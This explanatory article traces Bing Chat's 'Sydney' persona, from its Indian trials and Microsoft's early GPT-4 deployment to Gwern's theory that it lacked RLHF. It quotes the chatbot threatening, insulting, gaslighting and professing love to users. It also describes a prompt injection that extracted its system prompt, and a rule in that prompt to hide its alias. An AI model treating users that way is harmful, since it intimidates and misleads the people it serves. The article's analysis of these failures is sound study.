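# Mikhail Parakhin on the origins of Bing's Sydney, and the debate over which model it ran on

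## What was Sydney, and who is Mikhail Parakhin?

Sydney was Microsoft's internal codename for Bing Chat, a chat feature of its search engine, Bing. It became the popular name for the chatbot's personality after Microsoft opened a limited preview on 7 February 2023. Within days users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love, and on 17 February Microsoft sharply reduced the permitted length of conversations. The episode has held the interest of people who work on AI safety because ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released ten weeks before Bing Chat, seldom behaved this way, even though Bing Chat ran on a newer OpenAI model. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, answered users' questions in public in the weeks after the preview opened, and his answers are a good part of the first-hand evidence on what Sydney was.

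### The launch and the first ten days

In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) said the new Bing ran on a "next-generation OpenAI large language model" that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, but did not name the model. (A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues.) Microsoft gave the name Prometheus to the "collection of capabilities and techniques" it used to connect OpenAI's model to Bing's search results. Parakhin later used Prometheus for the model itself, and other writers have used it both ways, so readers can seldom tell from the word alone which is meant.

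The codename came out within three days. A user named Kevin Liu used a prompt injection, a message that made the chatbot print the hidden instructions Microsoft had placed ahead of every conversation. The journalist Benj Edwards reported on it on 10 February, according to the timeline in Simon Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). The instructions called the chatbot Sydney throughout, and one line that Willison reproduced forbids it to disclose "the internal alias 'Sydney'". Chatbots can make up such text, but BGR reported that Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, had confirmed the rules were genuine and explained that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat experience. The name was therefore older than the product, and Microsoft had been testing chat features on users in India since late 2020.

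The chatbot then began quarrelling with users, and the blogger thezvi collected the best-known exchanges in *AI #1*. When Marvin von Hagen, who had published the secret rules on Twitter, asked the chatbot about himself, it replied, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When another user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby, it insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user." In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. It told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that it loved him, and when he said he was married, it kept replying that he was unhappy with his wife.

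How much these cases prove depends on how hard the user had pushed. Roose had asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", an idea from Jung's psychology, and kept pressing after it tried to change the subject. "Venom", another persona reported in the press, appeared because the writer of the blog *Stratechery* had asked for an AI that was Sydney's opposite. The *Avatar* user had only been looking for a cinema. The *Times* printed Roose's whole transcript, so anyone can see which question drew which answer, whereas the Associated Press described and quoted from its conversation. These examples all spread because they were strange, and nobody outside Microsoft could work out how common such conversations were.

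Microsoft published its own account, *The new Bing & Edge*, on the evening of 15 February, judging by GeekWire's report the next morning. In this post on the first week of testing, the company wrote that 71 per cent of ratings on the AI-written search answers were favourable, a figure that does not cover long chats. Microsoft wrote that problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model would at times "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, found this explanation disingenuous. He told the Associated Press that the failures went well beyond tone, and that it was bizarre of Microsoft to have removed the guardrails OpenAI had built into ChatGPT.

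Two days later Microsoft acted on the first of the two causes it had given. A follow-up post, again titled *The new Bing & Edge*, limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new conversation, "so the model won't get confused". OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported the change on 17 February. Microsoft soon raised the daily limit to 60 turns and then, on 24 February, to 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). By mid-March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, users had 15 turns per session, the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began.

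### Parakhin and his posts

Parakhin announced the allowance of 100 turns on his personal Twitter account. He had trained as a physicist in Russia before he turned to machine learning. According to GeekWire, he worked at Microsoft from 2007 to 2014, spent five years at the Russian search company Yandex, where he was chief technology officer, and then returned to Microsoft for five more years. Semafor gave his title in February 2023 as CEO for advertising and web services, a division that included Bing. He left in 2024, after Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman to lead a new AI organisation, and joined the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify as chief technology officer. He held that post in April 2026, when he talked about Sydney at the end of a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*. He no longer holds it. Scott (2026), in *Shopify CTO Mikhail Parakhin to depart after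 two years*, reported in October that he was stepping down to become an adviser to the company.

Parakhin's accounts in the interview and on Twitter have different weaknesses. He gave the interview from memory, three years after the launch, in answer to a request for fun anecdotes. He wrote the Twitter posts during the events, but they are one- or two-sentence replies to strangers about a product he was trying to sell. When a user complained of a hostile conversation, he apologised and explained that in long exchanges the model lost track of who had said what and continued the argument. When another user wrote that Microsoft now made people restart their conversations after 10 to 15 messages, and called this a fix of a sort, he replied that it was the fastest way but not the best one. These replies are candid and more specific than anything in Microsoft's official posts, but they are loosely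 worded, and he could be wrong. He wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but Semafor found such complaints on a Microsoft forum, and Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Parakhin's posts are scattered among thousands of others on X, then called Twitter. Most people who cite them today rely on a compilation by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who often writes about AI. He began it in the weeks after the launch, in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong. Gwern copied a few dozen of Parakhin's replies, often with the questions that prompted them, grouped them by subject and added his own remarks, many of them scathing. The copies seem faithful, since Semafor independently quoted the post about "several markets" with the same wording. But the selection may not be representative, because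 Gwern had proposed a theory of what Sydney was before he collected the posts, and he chose the ones he found relevant. He also openly left out a group of replies to screenshots of alarming chats because he thought they were all alike.

### How a chatbot is made

The theory concerned Sydney's training, and it makes little sense without some idea of how companies turn a language model into an assistant.

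Engineers first train a base model. They feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, piece by piece, adjusting it after each piece to give a higher probability to whatever came next. The finished model continues any text in the way such texts usually continue. It writes the second half of a recipe when given the first. It may answer a question or add four more, since lists of questions are common on the web.

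To get answers more reliably, the engineers collect sample dialogues in which an assistant responds well to a user's request, and train the model further on them. This is called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but the text is now an assistant's reply.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and people judge which is better. Engineers use many such judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which estimates how highly a person would rate a reply. The chatbot then writes replies to many messages, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. In symbols, supervised fine-tuning raises log *p*(*y* | *x*), the log-probability of a reply *y* that a person wrote to a message *x*, whereas RLHF raises the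 expected score *r*(*x*, *y*) of replies that the chatbot itself writes, usually minus a penalty for becoming too different from its starting version.

The system prompt comes last and involves no training. It is a block of instructions that the company puts in front of each conversation, and the model reads it as the opening of the text it has to continue. The rules that Liu extracted were Sydney's system prompt, or part of it. A system prompt can also contain few-shot examples, which are short sample exchanges for the model to follow. Bing Chat added web search results to the same text, so a conversation could include news stories about the chatbot's own misbehaviour. At least one safeguard sat outside the model. During Roose's conversation, a list of destructive acts appeared on the screen and was then replaced by a stock apology.

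Suppose a hostile user tells a chatbot that it has the year wrong, the chatbot repeats its claim, and the user calls it stupid. If eight in ten people insulted this way in the model's training text hit back (an invented figure), a model that imitates the text well will hit back about eight times in ten. Each angry reply makes the conversation look more like a quarrel, which makes another angry reply more likely. A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced some angry replies during that training, but raters or the reward model gave them low scores, and the training made them rarer. When the same user insults this model, it will most likely apologize or offer to look up the date.

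The contrast is less clear in practice. A model trained only to imitate sample dialogues will also learn to stay polite if plenty of them show an assistant staying polite with an abusive user. But few people think to write the late turns of a long argument about the date, and where the samples give no guidance, the model falls back on what it learned from the web. RLHF has a similar gap, since it can only correct replies that come up during training, and it reinforces whatever the raters like, which may not be courtesy. A belligerent chatbot is therefore some evidence that its makers did little RLHF, but they might also have done it poorly or hastily. Microsoft's remark that the model reflected the user's tone fits an imitative model fairly well, though it describes only the model's behaviour, not its training.

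Some people use "fine-tuning" only for supervised training on examples, while others use it for any further training of an existing model, including RLHF. Gwern uses the narrow sense, but another commenter in the same LessWrong discussion objected that practitioners generally use the broad one. If a Microsoft engineer wrote that Sydney had been "fine-tuned", a reader who assumed the narrow sense would conclude that it had learned from sample dialogues and perhaps nothing more. A reader who assumed the broad sense couldn't tell whether RLHF had been used.

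### Two questions

In February 2023 people asked which model was behind Sydney and how it had been trained, often together. Gwern's theory was that Sydney was a GPT-4, the successor to the models behind ChatGPT, and that it had received little or no RLHF. Either claim could be true without the other. OpenAI could have given a GPT-4 months of RLHF before handing it over, and Microsoft could have taken an older model and trained it further only on sample dialogues. The phrase "early GPT-4", which later became the usual description, means only that the model came before the version OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It doesn't indicate how much assistant training the model had received.

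Bing Chat solved problems that ChatGPT could not solve, which bears on the first question. So does Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), which lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind the product. The insults bear mostly on the second question. Narayanan, in complaining that Microsoft had removed the model's guardrails, assumed that it once had them, but on Gwern's theory nobody had yet added them. Microsoft's launch announcement does not help answer the second question, because it did not explain whether Microsoft had customised the model for search by training it further or by writing a long system prompt and attaching a search engine.

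## Which models ran under the name Sydney before February 2023?

### Parakhin's two accounts

In February 2023, Parakhin wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year. Another user asked which ones, and he replied, "Mostly India and Indonesia." He was then asked whether the new product was fundamentally different from what Microsoft had launched two years earlier or much the same model. "It was all gradual iterations," he answered. He said the first version ran on a model he called Turing-Megatron, and the current one on "the best model OpenAI has produced to date".

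Turing-Megatron is Parakhin's name for Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and NVIDIA built together and announced in October 2021. With 530 billion parameters, it was one of the largest language models of its time. Microsoft called its language models Turing and NVIDIA called its models Megatron, and Parakhin apologised, with a smiley, for putting Turing first.

In his answer, Parakhin identifies only the first and last models and gives no dates. "Gradual" is also an odd word for the change, because replacing Microsoft's model with OpenAI's means swapping the whole neural network at once. A team can gradually improve a product by rewriting its instructions, its connection to search and the sample dialogues it learns from. He may have meant that the product around the model changed gradually, or that his team worked through several increasingly strong models.

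Three years later he told Latent Space the same story in more detail. He said Microsoft first shipped Sydney in India, where it went unnoticed for a long time, and that the first version "didn't even have OpenAI model under it". He described the model as a collaboration between Microsoft and NVIDIA, so he probably meant Turing-Megatron specifically, rather than Microsoft's models in general. Few people had used a large language model by then, and some users thought Sydney was a prank and that people must be writing the replies. He also remembered complaints that the chatbot was "gaslighting" users, or insisting on falsehoods until they doubted their own judgment.

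The two accounts agree about the first model. Their agreement after three years is some evidence that they are right, but both come from Parakhin. In the interview he named another person who would know, Andrew McNamara, Sydney's first development lead, who by then also worked at Shopify. Parakhin did not mention in either account that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on users in India before the launch, which the company had admitted by the time of the interview.

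### What ran in late 2020?

Microsoft's press office gave an earlier starting date. Caitlin Roulston, the spokeswoman who had confirmed the leaked rules, told the Verge that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models". She said the company had begun testing this feature in India in late 2020, according to Mollman's (2023) Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Futurism received a nearly identical statement, with "more than a year ago" in place of "in India in late 2020". Both can be true, since late 2020 was more than two years before the launch, but a reader of the second version would have guessed a much shorter trial.

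The earlier date, late 2020, is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's account. If tests began then and the first Sydney ran on Turing-Megatron, Microsoft was testing the model on the public most of a year before announcing it. That would have been a long gap for a model of that size, although companies do use models internally before announcing them, and a smaller or unfinished version of the joint model might have been ready.

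A simpler explanation is that a different model ran first. Roulston spoke of "earlier models", and her date is for the chat feature, which may have existed before anyone called it Sydney. Microsoft could have used Turing-NLG, for example, a much smaller language model it had announced in February 2020, though no public evidence connects that model to the Indian tests. Parakhin might then have used "first" to mean the first version called Sydney, or the first he thought worth mentioning. His remark that Sydney had been in several markets "for a year" fits this reading, since it puts the start in early 2022, a few months after the announcement of Megatron-Turing NLG. However, the person questioning him on Twitter had put the original launch two years back, in early 2021, and Parakhin named Turing-Megatron without correcting the date. This is only weak evidence against the reading, because people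 often let such details pass in a quick reply.

The arrival of GPT-4 is easier to date. In a February 2023 blog post about building the new Bing, Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's corporate vice president for search and artificial intelligence, wrote that OpenAI had shared its "next generation GPT model" with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. He described it as much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. It was almost certainly GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023, GeekWire reported, that an early version of GPT-4 had powered the new Bing preview. No version of Sydney can therefore have run on GPT-4 before the summer of 2022.

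Parakhin's phrase "gradual iterations" allows for an older OpenAI model in between, such as one of the GPT-3 series. Ribas's account makes that less likely. He wrote that seeing the new model inspired his team to explore building GPT's abilities into Bing search, which would be a strange thing to write if an OpenAI model had already been answering Bing users in India. However, he may have been thinking only of the main search product and not of a small trial abroad.

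### The complaint of 23 November 2022

A week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. She wrote that it had become rude after she compared it to a robot named Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, it told her that nobody would listen to her or believe her, and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When she said she might share screenshots, it called her "either delusional or paranoid". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot rejected the user's feedback and said, "I am perfect and superior. I am enlightened and transcendent."

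Another user wrote in the thread that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. On 5 December someone posted an argument with the chatbot about who ran Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October. Futurism reported that the chatbot insisted Parag Agrawal was still chief executive and, when the user objected that Musk now owned the company, accused the user of spreading disinformation. This closely resembles the later argument about the *Avatar* film, in which Bing Chat was wrong about the year and blamed the user.

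Neither Fortune nor Futurism could confirm that the transcripts were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment when Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, first suspected a hoax but then decided it was not one. The best reason to agree with him is the dates, because in November 2022 the public did not know the name Sydney and nobody could have copied the manner of a chatbot that became famous three months later. A forger would have had to later alter dated posts on Microsoft's own website. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives, as Willison noted in July 2025.

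The thread contradicts Parakhin's claim of "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he made the claim on a Sunday, probably 19 February. The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention on Mastodon to the thread.

Parakhin's later admission that his team had missed some cases may well be the whole explanation. The Microsoft representative who answered Gupta did not recognise the product and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" If the support staff had never heard of Sydney, they had no obvious way to pass a complaint on to the people building it, and Parakhin could honestly have reported that nothing had reached him. He had also written that his team was concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI), and that this "angle of attack" came as a surprise. A team that thinks of hostility as something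 an attacker provokes may not look for it in ordinary users' complaints. But the thread does rule out the inference he invited, that a year of trials had given no warning of how Sydney would behave.

Parakhin's 2026 recollection is hard to reconcile with his 2023 claim. He connected complaints of gaslighting, which are this type of negative feedback, with the Indian trial of the Turing-Megatron version. If he knew about such complaints during the trial, his 2023 post was false when he wrote it. More probably, he learned of them afterwards. The November thread was widely discussed in the week after his post, and Willison had used the word "gaslighting" to describe it. Three years later, Parakhin could easily have remembered the complaints as part of Sydney's early history and forgotten when he first heard of them.

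### GPT-4 in India

Former OpenAI employees claimed that Microsoft had also tried GPT-4 on the Indian public, but their claim concerned safety procedure more than the history of Sydney. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to examine powerful models before release. In a policy document for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels above which a model needed a review before its first release or its deployment in a product. GPT-4 was among the models they had reviewed this way, but Microsoft did not say when. In describing the launch of Bing Chat, Microsoft mentioned several rounds of expert testing before the limited preview but no trials in India.

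On 4 June 2024 the *New York Times* published an article by Kevin Roose about a group of current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's organisers and a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told Roose that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described this as his only specific complaint in the article and added that Microsoft denied it. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, had told the *Times* that GPT-4 was not used in the Indian tests.

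Microsoft then changed its account, though the exact day is uncertain. It had done so by 8 August, when Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with questions about the company's treatment of whistleblowers. Warren and Trahan (2024) stated that Microsoft had at first denied the testing but reversed course after the former employee's report and press scrutiny. One of their questions mentioned "Microsoft's admission that an early version of GPT-4 was used in India". Their footnote for the reversal cites only the *Times* article of 4 June, so the newspaper had probably added Microsoft's new position to the online version by then.

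Some later coverage misdates Microsoft's first confirmation of the Indian tests. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of Altman, says Microsoft confirmed the tests only after the investigation was published. But Warren and Trahan had already treated the admission as a known fact in their letter twenty months earlier.

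The *New Yorker* investigation added to what was known about events inside OpenAI. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reported that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that OpenAI had advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff or Microsoft sought it and then acted without telling anyone.

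Two more accounts support this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft had released a test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, according to Windows Central's summary of the newspaper's report on Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2021, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. NeuronFeed reported that she told the federal court in Oakland that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

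These reports may not be independent, because Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell had all worked at OpenAI and could have heard about the incident in the same conversations there. Kokotajlo also presented it as something that colleagues believed. Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence than any of these reports, because the company controlled the servers, had denied the story and had nothing to gain by conceding it. It is reasonable to conclude that some Bing users in India received output from an early GPT-4 in 2022, before the joint board had approved the model. The number of users and the dates of the test are not public. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was running the chat feature called Sydney or some other part of Bing, since Warren and Trahan wrote only of "a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine".

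The admission also changes how to read Microsoft's February 2023 statements to reporters. Roulston's sentence about "earlier models" was true of the trial when it began in 2020. But reporters were asking because of a November 2022 thread, and an answer about the 2020 models let them assume that Indian users had encountered nothing newer.

### Which model wrote the November replies?

No public statement identifies it, and the thread itself offers little to go on.

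The Sydney that Gupta complained about in November 2022 could have been running on GPT-4. Microsoft received the model that summer and tested it in India before the end of the year. But companies usually try a new model on a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one, so an older Sydney was probably still answering people in November, and Gupta could have been talking to either version.

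The style of the replies is slight evidence for GPT-4. Their short, repetitive sentences and contempt for the user closely resemble Sydney's replies in February 2023, when the model certainly was a GPT-4. But Parakhin said in 2026 that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping Sydney's personality. If the team carried its instructions and sample dialogues over from one model to the next, as "gradual iterations" would suggest, two quite different models could have ended up sounding much the same. A correct solution to a difficult problem would be better evidence of a stronger model, but reporters quoted only insults, boasts and errors from the thread.

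The argument about Twitter does not help date the model. A language model's knowledge stops roughly where its training text stops. Agrawal became Twitter's chief executive in November 2021, a month after the announcement of Megatron-Turing NLG, and OpenAI has said that most of GPT-4's training text ends in September 2021. Neither model is likely to have learned of his appointment in its original training, so the name probably came from search results, later training or the user.

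Parakhin's memory of the gaslighting complaints is the only testimony that might bear directly on which model produced the replies. If he was thinking of the November thread, he was attributing its replies to Turing-Megatron. But he did not mention the thread or a date, and he was telling an anecdote about how little people then knew about language models, so the order of his sentences is weak evidence. The dates and the style together make it somewhat more likely that GPT-4 produced the replies, though a single log entry from Microsoft could overturn that conclusion.

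## Why did Gwern think Sydney was a GPT-4 with little or no RLHF?

Gwern posted his theory on 17 February 2023, the day Microsoft limited Bing Chat's conversations to five turns. It was a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger had collected the alarming conversations and was surprised at how much worse they were than ChatGPT's failures. Gwern used public statements and gossip to try to deduce what Microsoft could have built in the time it had, and ended by asking readers whether Sydney did anything that supervised fine-tuning could not explain.

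### What Microsoft could have built

Gwern first considered which model Sydney ran on. Microsoft had called it more powerful than ChatGPT, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, declined to confirm or deny that it was GPT-4. OpenAI was rumoured to have finished GPT-4 and to be releasing it soon. Sydney also answered faster than ChatGPT. Gwern connected this with another rumour, that GPT-4 had a sparse design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, but he acknowledged that Microsoft might just have given Sydney more hardware.

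He later also cited a riddle that a user had given Bing Chat in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The chatbot had to decode the message, round the square root of 7 down and add 1 to get 3, and then name three celebrities whose first names begin with the third letter of the alphabet. It answered with Catherine Zeta-Jones, Chris Pratt and Ciara. Gwern thought a search engine couldn't have helped with this, so the model itself must be strong. When another commenter tried the riddle on ChatGPT, it sometimes succeeded, but on one attempt it decoded "celebrities" as "celeries" and offered Celery, Carl and Cathy. The two chatbots may have differed in reliability, but one good answer from Bing Chat isn't enough to show by how much.

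Gwern saw OpenAI and Microsoft as wary allies that shared as little as possible. Microsoft seemed to run OpenAI's models on its own servers, which required a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It did not need the user feedback and paid raters' work behind ChatGPT, which Gwern called OpenAI's "crown jewels", or the RLHF code.

Without these, Microsoft would have had to build its own RLHF, and Gwern thought there was no time. Bing Chat opened ten weeks after ChatGPT, whose success, he believed, had turned an ordinary project into a race to launch before Google. Nadella had spoken of seeing the model in the summer of 2022, so Microsoft might have had six months. But OpenAI and DeepMind had been working on learning from human preferences since 2016 or 2017, with some of the best specialists. RLHF is also hard to get working reliably, whereas supervised fine-tuning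 needs little more than ordinary training code and a set of good examples. Gwern argued that an engineer whose job depended on shipping in two months would choose fine-tuning.

He concluded that Microsoft had fine-tuned a GPT-4 on whatever dialogues it had. It would have had plenty, because it had been making chatbots for about a decade, including Xiaoice, which was popular with young people in China. Gwern suspected that this data explained Sydney's emoji and its adolescent style of manipulation. He also guessed that the samples included a long set of instructions containing the name Sydney, and that the model had memorised them. That would explain why Microsoft had failed to get rid of the name. A commenter who had extracted the instructions many times disagreed, because they had changed when Microsoft updated Bing a few days earlier, as a system prompt would. The commenter was probably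 right, because Microsoft had confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine.

Gwern's argument is weakest where it uses what OpenAI withheld from Microsoft to infer how the model was trained. Gwern gave good reasons to doubt that Microsoft did its own RLHF, but OpenAI could have done some before handing over the weights, without revealing its feedback data or code.

### Sydney's behaviour as evidence

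Much of Gwern's case therefore depends on his reading of the conversations. The repetition impressed him most. Another commenter had noticed that Bing Chat would repeat a phrase over and over with a small change at the end each time. Base models are prone to this because once a sentence has appeared twice in a text, a third appearance is a good prediction, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Human raters dislike such loops, so RLHF makes them rare. Gwern wrote that he basically never saw them in models with RLHF.

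A chatbot can become repetitive for other reasons. The commenter who described the pattern was unsure of the cause and wondered whether the model had an unusual design. Someone else suspected the system prompt, whose rules were themselves repetitive. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that two earlier models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA, did not repeat themselves this much although neither had received RLHF. If that is right, leaving out RLHF was not enough to produce the loops, and Microsoft must also have done the supervised training badly, which the commenter was happy to believe.

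Gwern's second piece of evidence was how conversations deteriorated. A model that learns by imitation is trained on few examples of how to continue once a conversation has gone wrong, so one mistake makes another more likely. Gwern called this the DAgger problem, after an algorithm designed to fix it.

A simple model shows why length matters so much. Suppose a chatbot has a probability *ε* of going wrong at each turn and never recovers once it does. The probability that turn *t* is bad is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*t*, or roughly *εt* when *εt* is small, so the expected number of bad turns in a conversation of *T* turns is about *εT*²/2. If the chatbot recovered after every mistake, the number would be only *εT*. With an invented *ε* of 1 per cent, the chatbot that never recovers averages about 0.15 bad turns in a conversation of 5 turns and 1.15 in one of 15. Tripling the length therefore multiplies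 its bad turns by nearly eight, while those of a chatbot that always recovers only triple, from 0.05 to 0.15.

Gwern thought ChatGPT "snapped out of" its errors because RLHF trains a model on its own replies, including the bad ones. He called Microsoft's limit on turns a crude hack that ended conversations before errors could build up. This build-up does fit an imitative model, but a company that ran RLHF mostly on short exchanges might have ended up with a similar chatbot.

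He also found that Sydney's poems were more varied than ChatGPT's, and that Sydney would attempt verse without rhymes, which ChatGPT generally refused to write. Heavy RLHF tends to narrow a model's range, so this variety was modest evidence for his view that didn't depend on Sydney's hostility.

Another commenter offered Gwern a further argument. Anthropic researchers had reported that large models tend to agree with whatever political views the user expresses. When the commenter repeated the test on OpenAI's models, none of the base models was sycophantic, but some of those with further training were. Sydney was strikingly disagreeable, which would suggest that it was close to a base model. Gwern wasn't persuaded. He replied that Sydney was polite enough until someone started an argument, and that from selected screenshots, with an unknown prompt and changing search results, he couldn't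 tell a chatbot that agreed with users 50 per cent of the time from one that agreed 75 per cent of the time. The same caution applies to most inferences from those screenshots, including some of Gwern's.

### Sarah Bird's description of the safety work

Gwern then found a talk from the launch event in which Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for new foundational models, described her team's safety work on the model. He tidied up the automatic transcript of her remarks, which ran to about 1,100 words, and posted extracts in the thread.

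Bird said that Microsoft was working with OpenAI to "improve the model behavior through fine-tuning", but she said more about a testing system. Her team had the new model play a hostile user and hold thousands of potentially harmful conversations with Bing, such as asking for help planning an attack on a school. The team then turned expert linguists' guidelines for labelling data into instructions for the model, and revised them until its labels largely agreed with the experts'. The model labelled conversations automatically, so the engineers could see where Bing failed, try a fix and test again.

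Gwern was struck that Bird never mentioned reinforcement learning, reward models or ChatGPT. Bird's account sounded to him like a traditional software company collecting examples of bad behaviour and building filters to catch them. Such filters would stop obvious violence but miss anything the engineers had not thought of, and they would struggle with long conversations in which each message can look harmless on its own. He also took the "thousands" of conversations as a sign that Microsoft's model had probably not had RLHF, because people had needed ingenuity to make ChatGPT misbehave, while Microsoft could produce violations by the thousand.

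But Bird said only that the simulated user held thousands of *potentially* harmful conversations to see how Bing would react, and she gave no figure for how often it reacted badly. The model's ability to play an attacker is also weak evidence that it had little or no RLHF, since models with RLHF can play unpleasant characters too, and her team might have used a less restricted version for that role.

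Bird's silence about RLHF is better evidence, though not strong. She was describing Microsoft's work to a general audience at a product launch, so she might not have mentioned RLHF even if it had been used. If OpenAI had done it, she could have included it under "fine-tuning", in the broad sense of the word. If speakers in her position would leave RLHF out half the time even when it had been used, her silence should only double the odds that there was none. Her labelling system doesn't settle the matter either, since engineers could use the same labels to choose examples for supervised training, build a filter or train a reward model.

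Gwern's fallback was that even if OpenAI had delivered a model with RLHF, Microsoft might have undone most of it by fine-tuning the model on dialogues afterwards, which would turn it back into an imitator. He admitted that he knew of no case where anyone had tried this. The fallback makes his theory harder to refute, but it also changes the theory, because damaging a model's RLHF by accident is a different mistake from skipping RLHF.

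### Rival explanations

Hubinger had suggested what he called the scary hypothesis, that Microsoft's model was larger than ChatGPT's and that failures of this sort are harder to remove from larger models. A commenter answered with a "dismissive" hypothesis, that perhaps Microsoft had used RLHF to give the chatbot a different character from the usual deferential assistant, and had chosen the character badly. That explanation looks more plausible now, since Parakhin has said how much effort his team put into Sydney's personality. It accounts for the emoji and the assertiveness more easily than for the repetition, which nobody would have chosen.

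A reply to that commenter listed several more possibilities. The first, essentially Gwern's theory, was that Microsoft and OpenAI had made little or no effort at RLHF. Another was that they had done RLHF with different raters and instructions. RLHF might also be path-dependent, so that small accidents early in training lead to very different personalities. Finally, the engineers might have distilled the model, which means training a small model to copy a large one. Distillation would explain Sydney's speed at least as well as a sparse design.

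The last suggestion was that the model had received too much RLHF. A reward model only approximates what people like, so if engineers train a chatbot against it for too long, the chatbot finds replies that score highly but that no person would want. The writer of the list thought Sydney's personality resembled that of other over-optimised models. The poems count slightly against this, because over-optimisation usually makes a model's output more uniform. Still, someone familiar with such models could read the same conversations as Gwern and suspect the opposite fault, which shows how little the transcripts alone could establish about training.

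Another objection to Sydney being GPT-4 was its knowledge cutoff. The leaked rules put it in 2021, the same as ChatGPT's, and one commenter expected GPT-4 to know about 2022. Gwern distrusted the leaks, but he also argued that GPT-4 could have a 2021 cutoff. If Microsoft had the model by the summer of 2022, OpenAI must have gathered the training text well before that, and a product with a search engine could manage with an older model. He was right about the cutoff, since GPT-4's was also in 2021.

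The same commenter doubted that Microsoft would pay to run OpenAI's largest model, since a search company earns only a little advertising money per query. Google had just said it would release its chatbot, Bard, with a lightweight model that needed much less computing power. Gwern thought Google's choice might encourage Nadella to run a large model, because Microsoft had already spent tens of billions of dollars on Bing and wanted to take market share. But he granted that Sydney might be a smaller member of the GPT-4 family, which would explain why it seemed better than GPT-3 but less of an improvement than people expected. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had recently replaced the human ratings in RLHF with ratings by an AI, so Microsoft might not have needed OpenAI's feedback data. Gwern replied that Microsoft was unlikely to have adopted a research method published two weeks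 after ChatGPT's release.

Most outsiders were much less sure than Gwern that Sydney was a GPT-4. On Manifold, a website where users bet on future events, the market on this question stayed at 50 to 60 per cent until the official announcement, according to *Chat GPT-4 is already here!! Who could have seen that coming…*, by a Manifold employee.

### What depended on the answer

On Gwern's theory, Sydney's threats were not evidence that RLHF would fail to control future models, because nobody had properly tried it on Sydney. It would have been bad news for RLHF if OpenAI had given Sydney as much of it as ChatGPT and the larger model had still threatened people. One commenter called the lack of a proper attempt the good news. Gwern agreed about Sydney but added that users had already shown the problems with RLHF by getting ChatGPT to break its rules.

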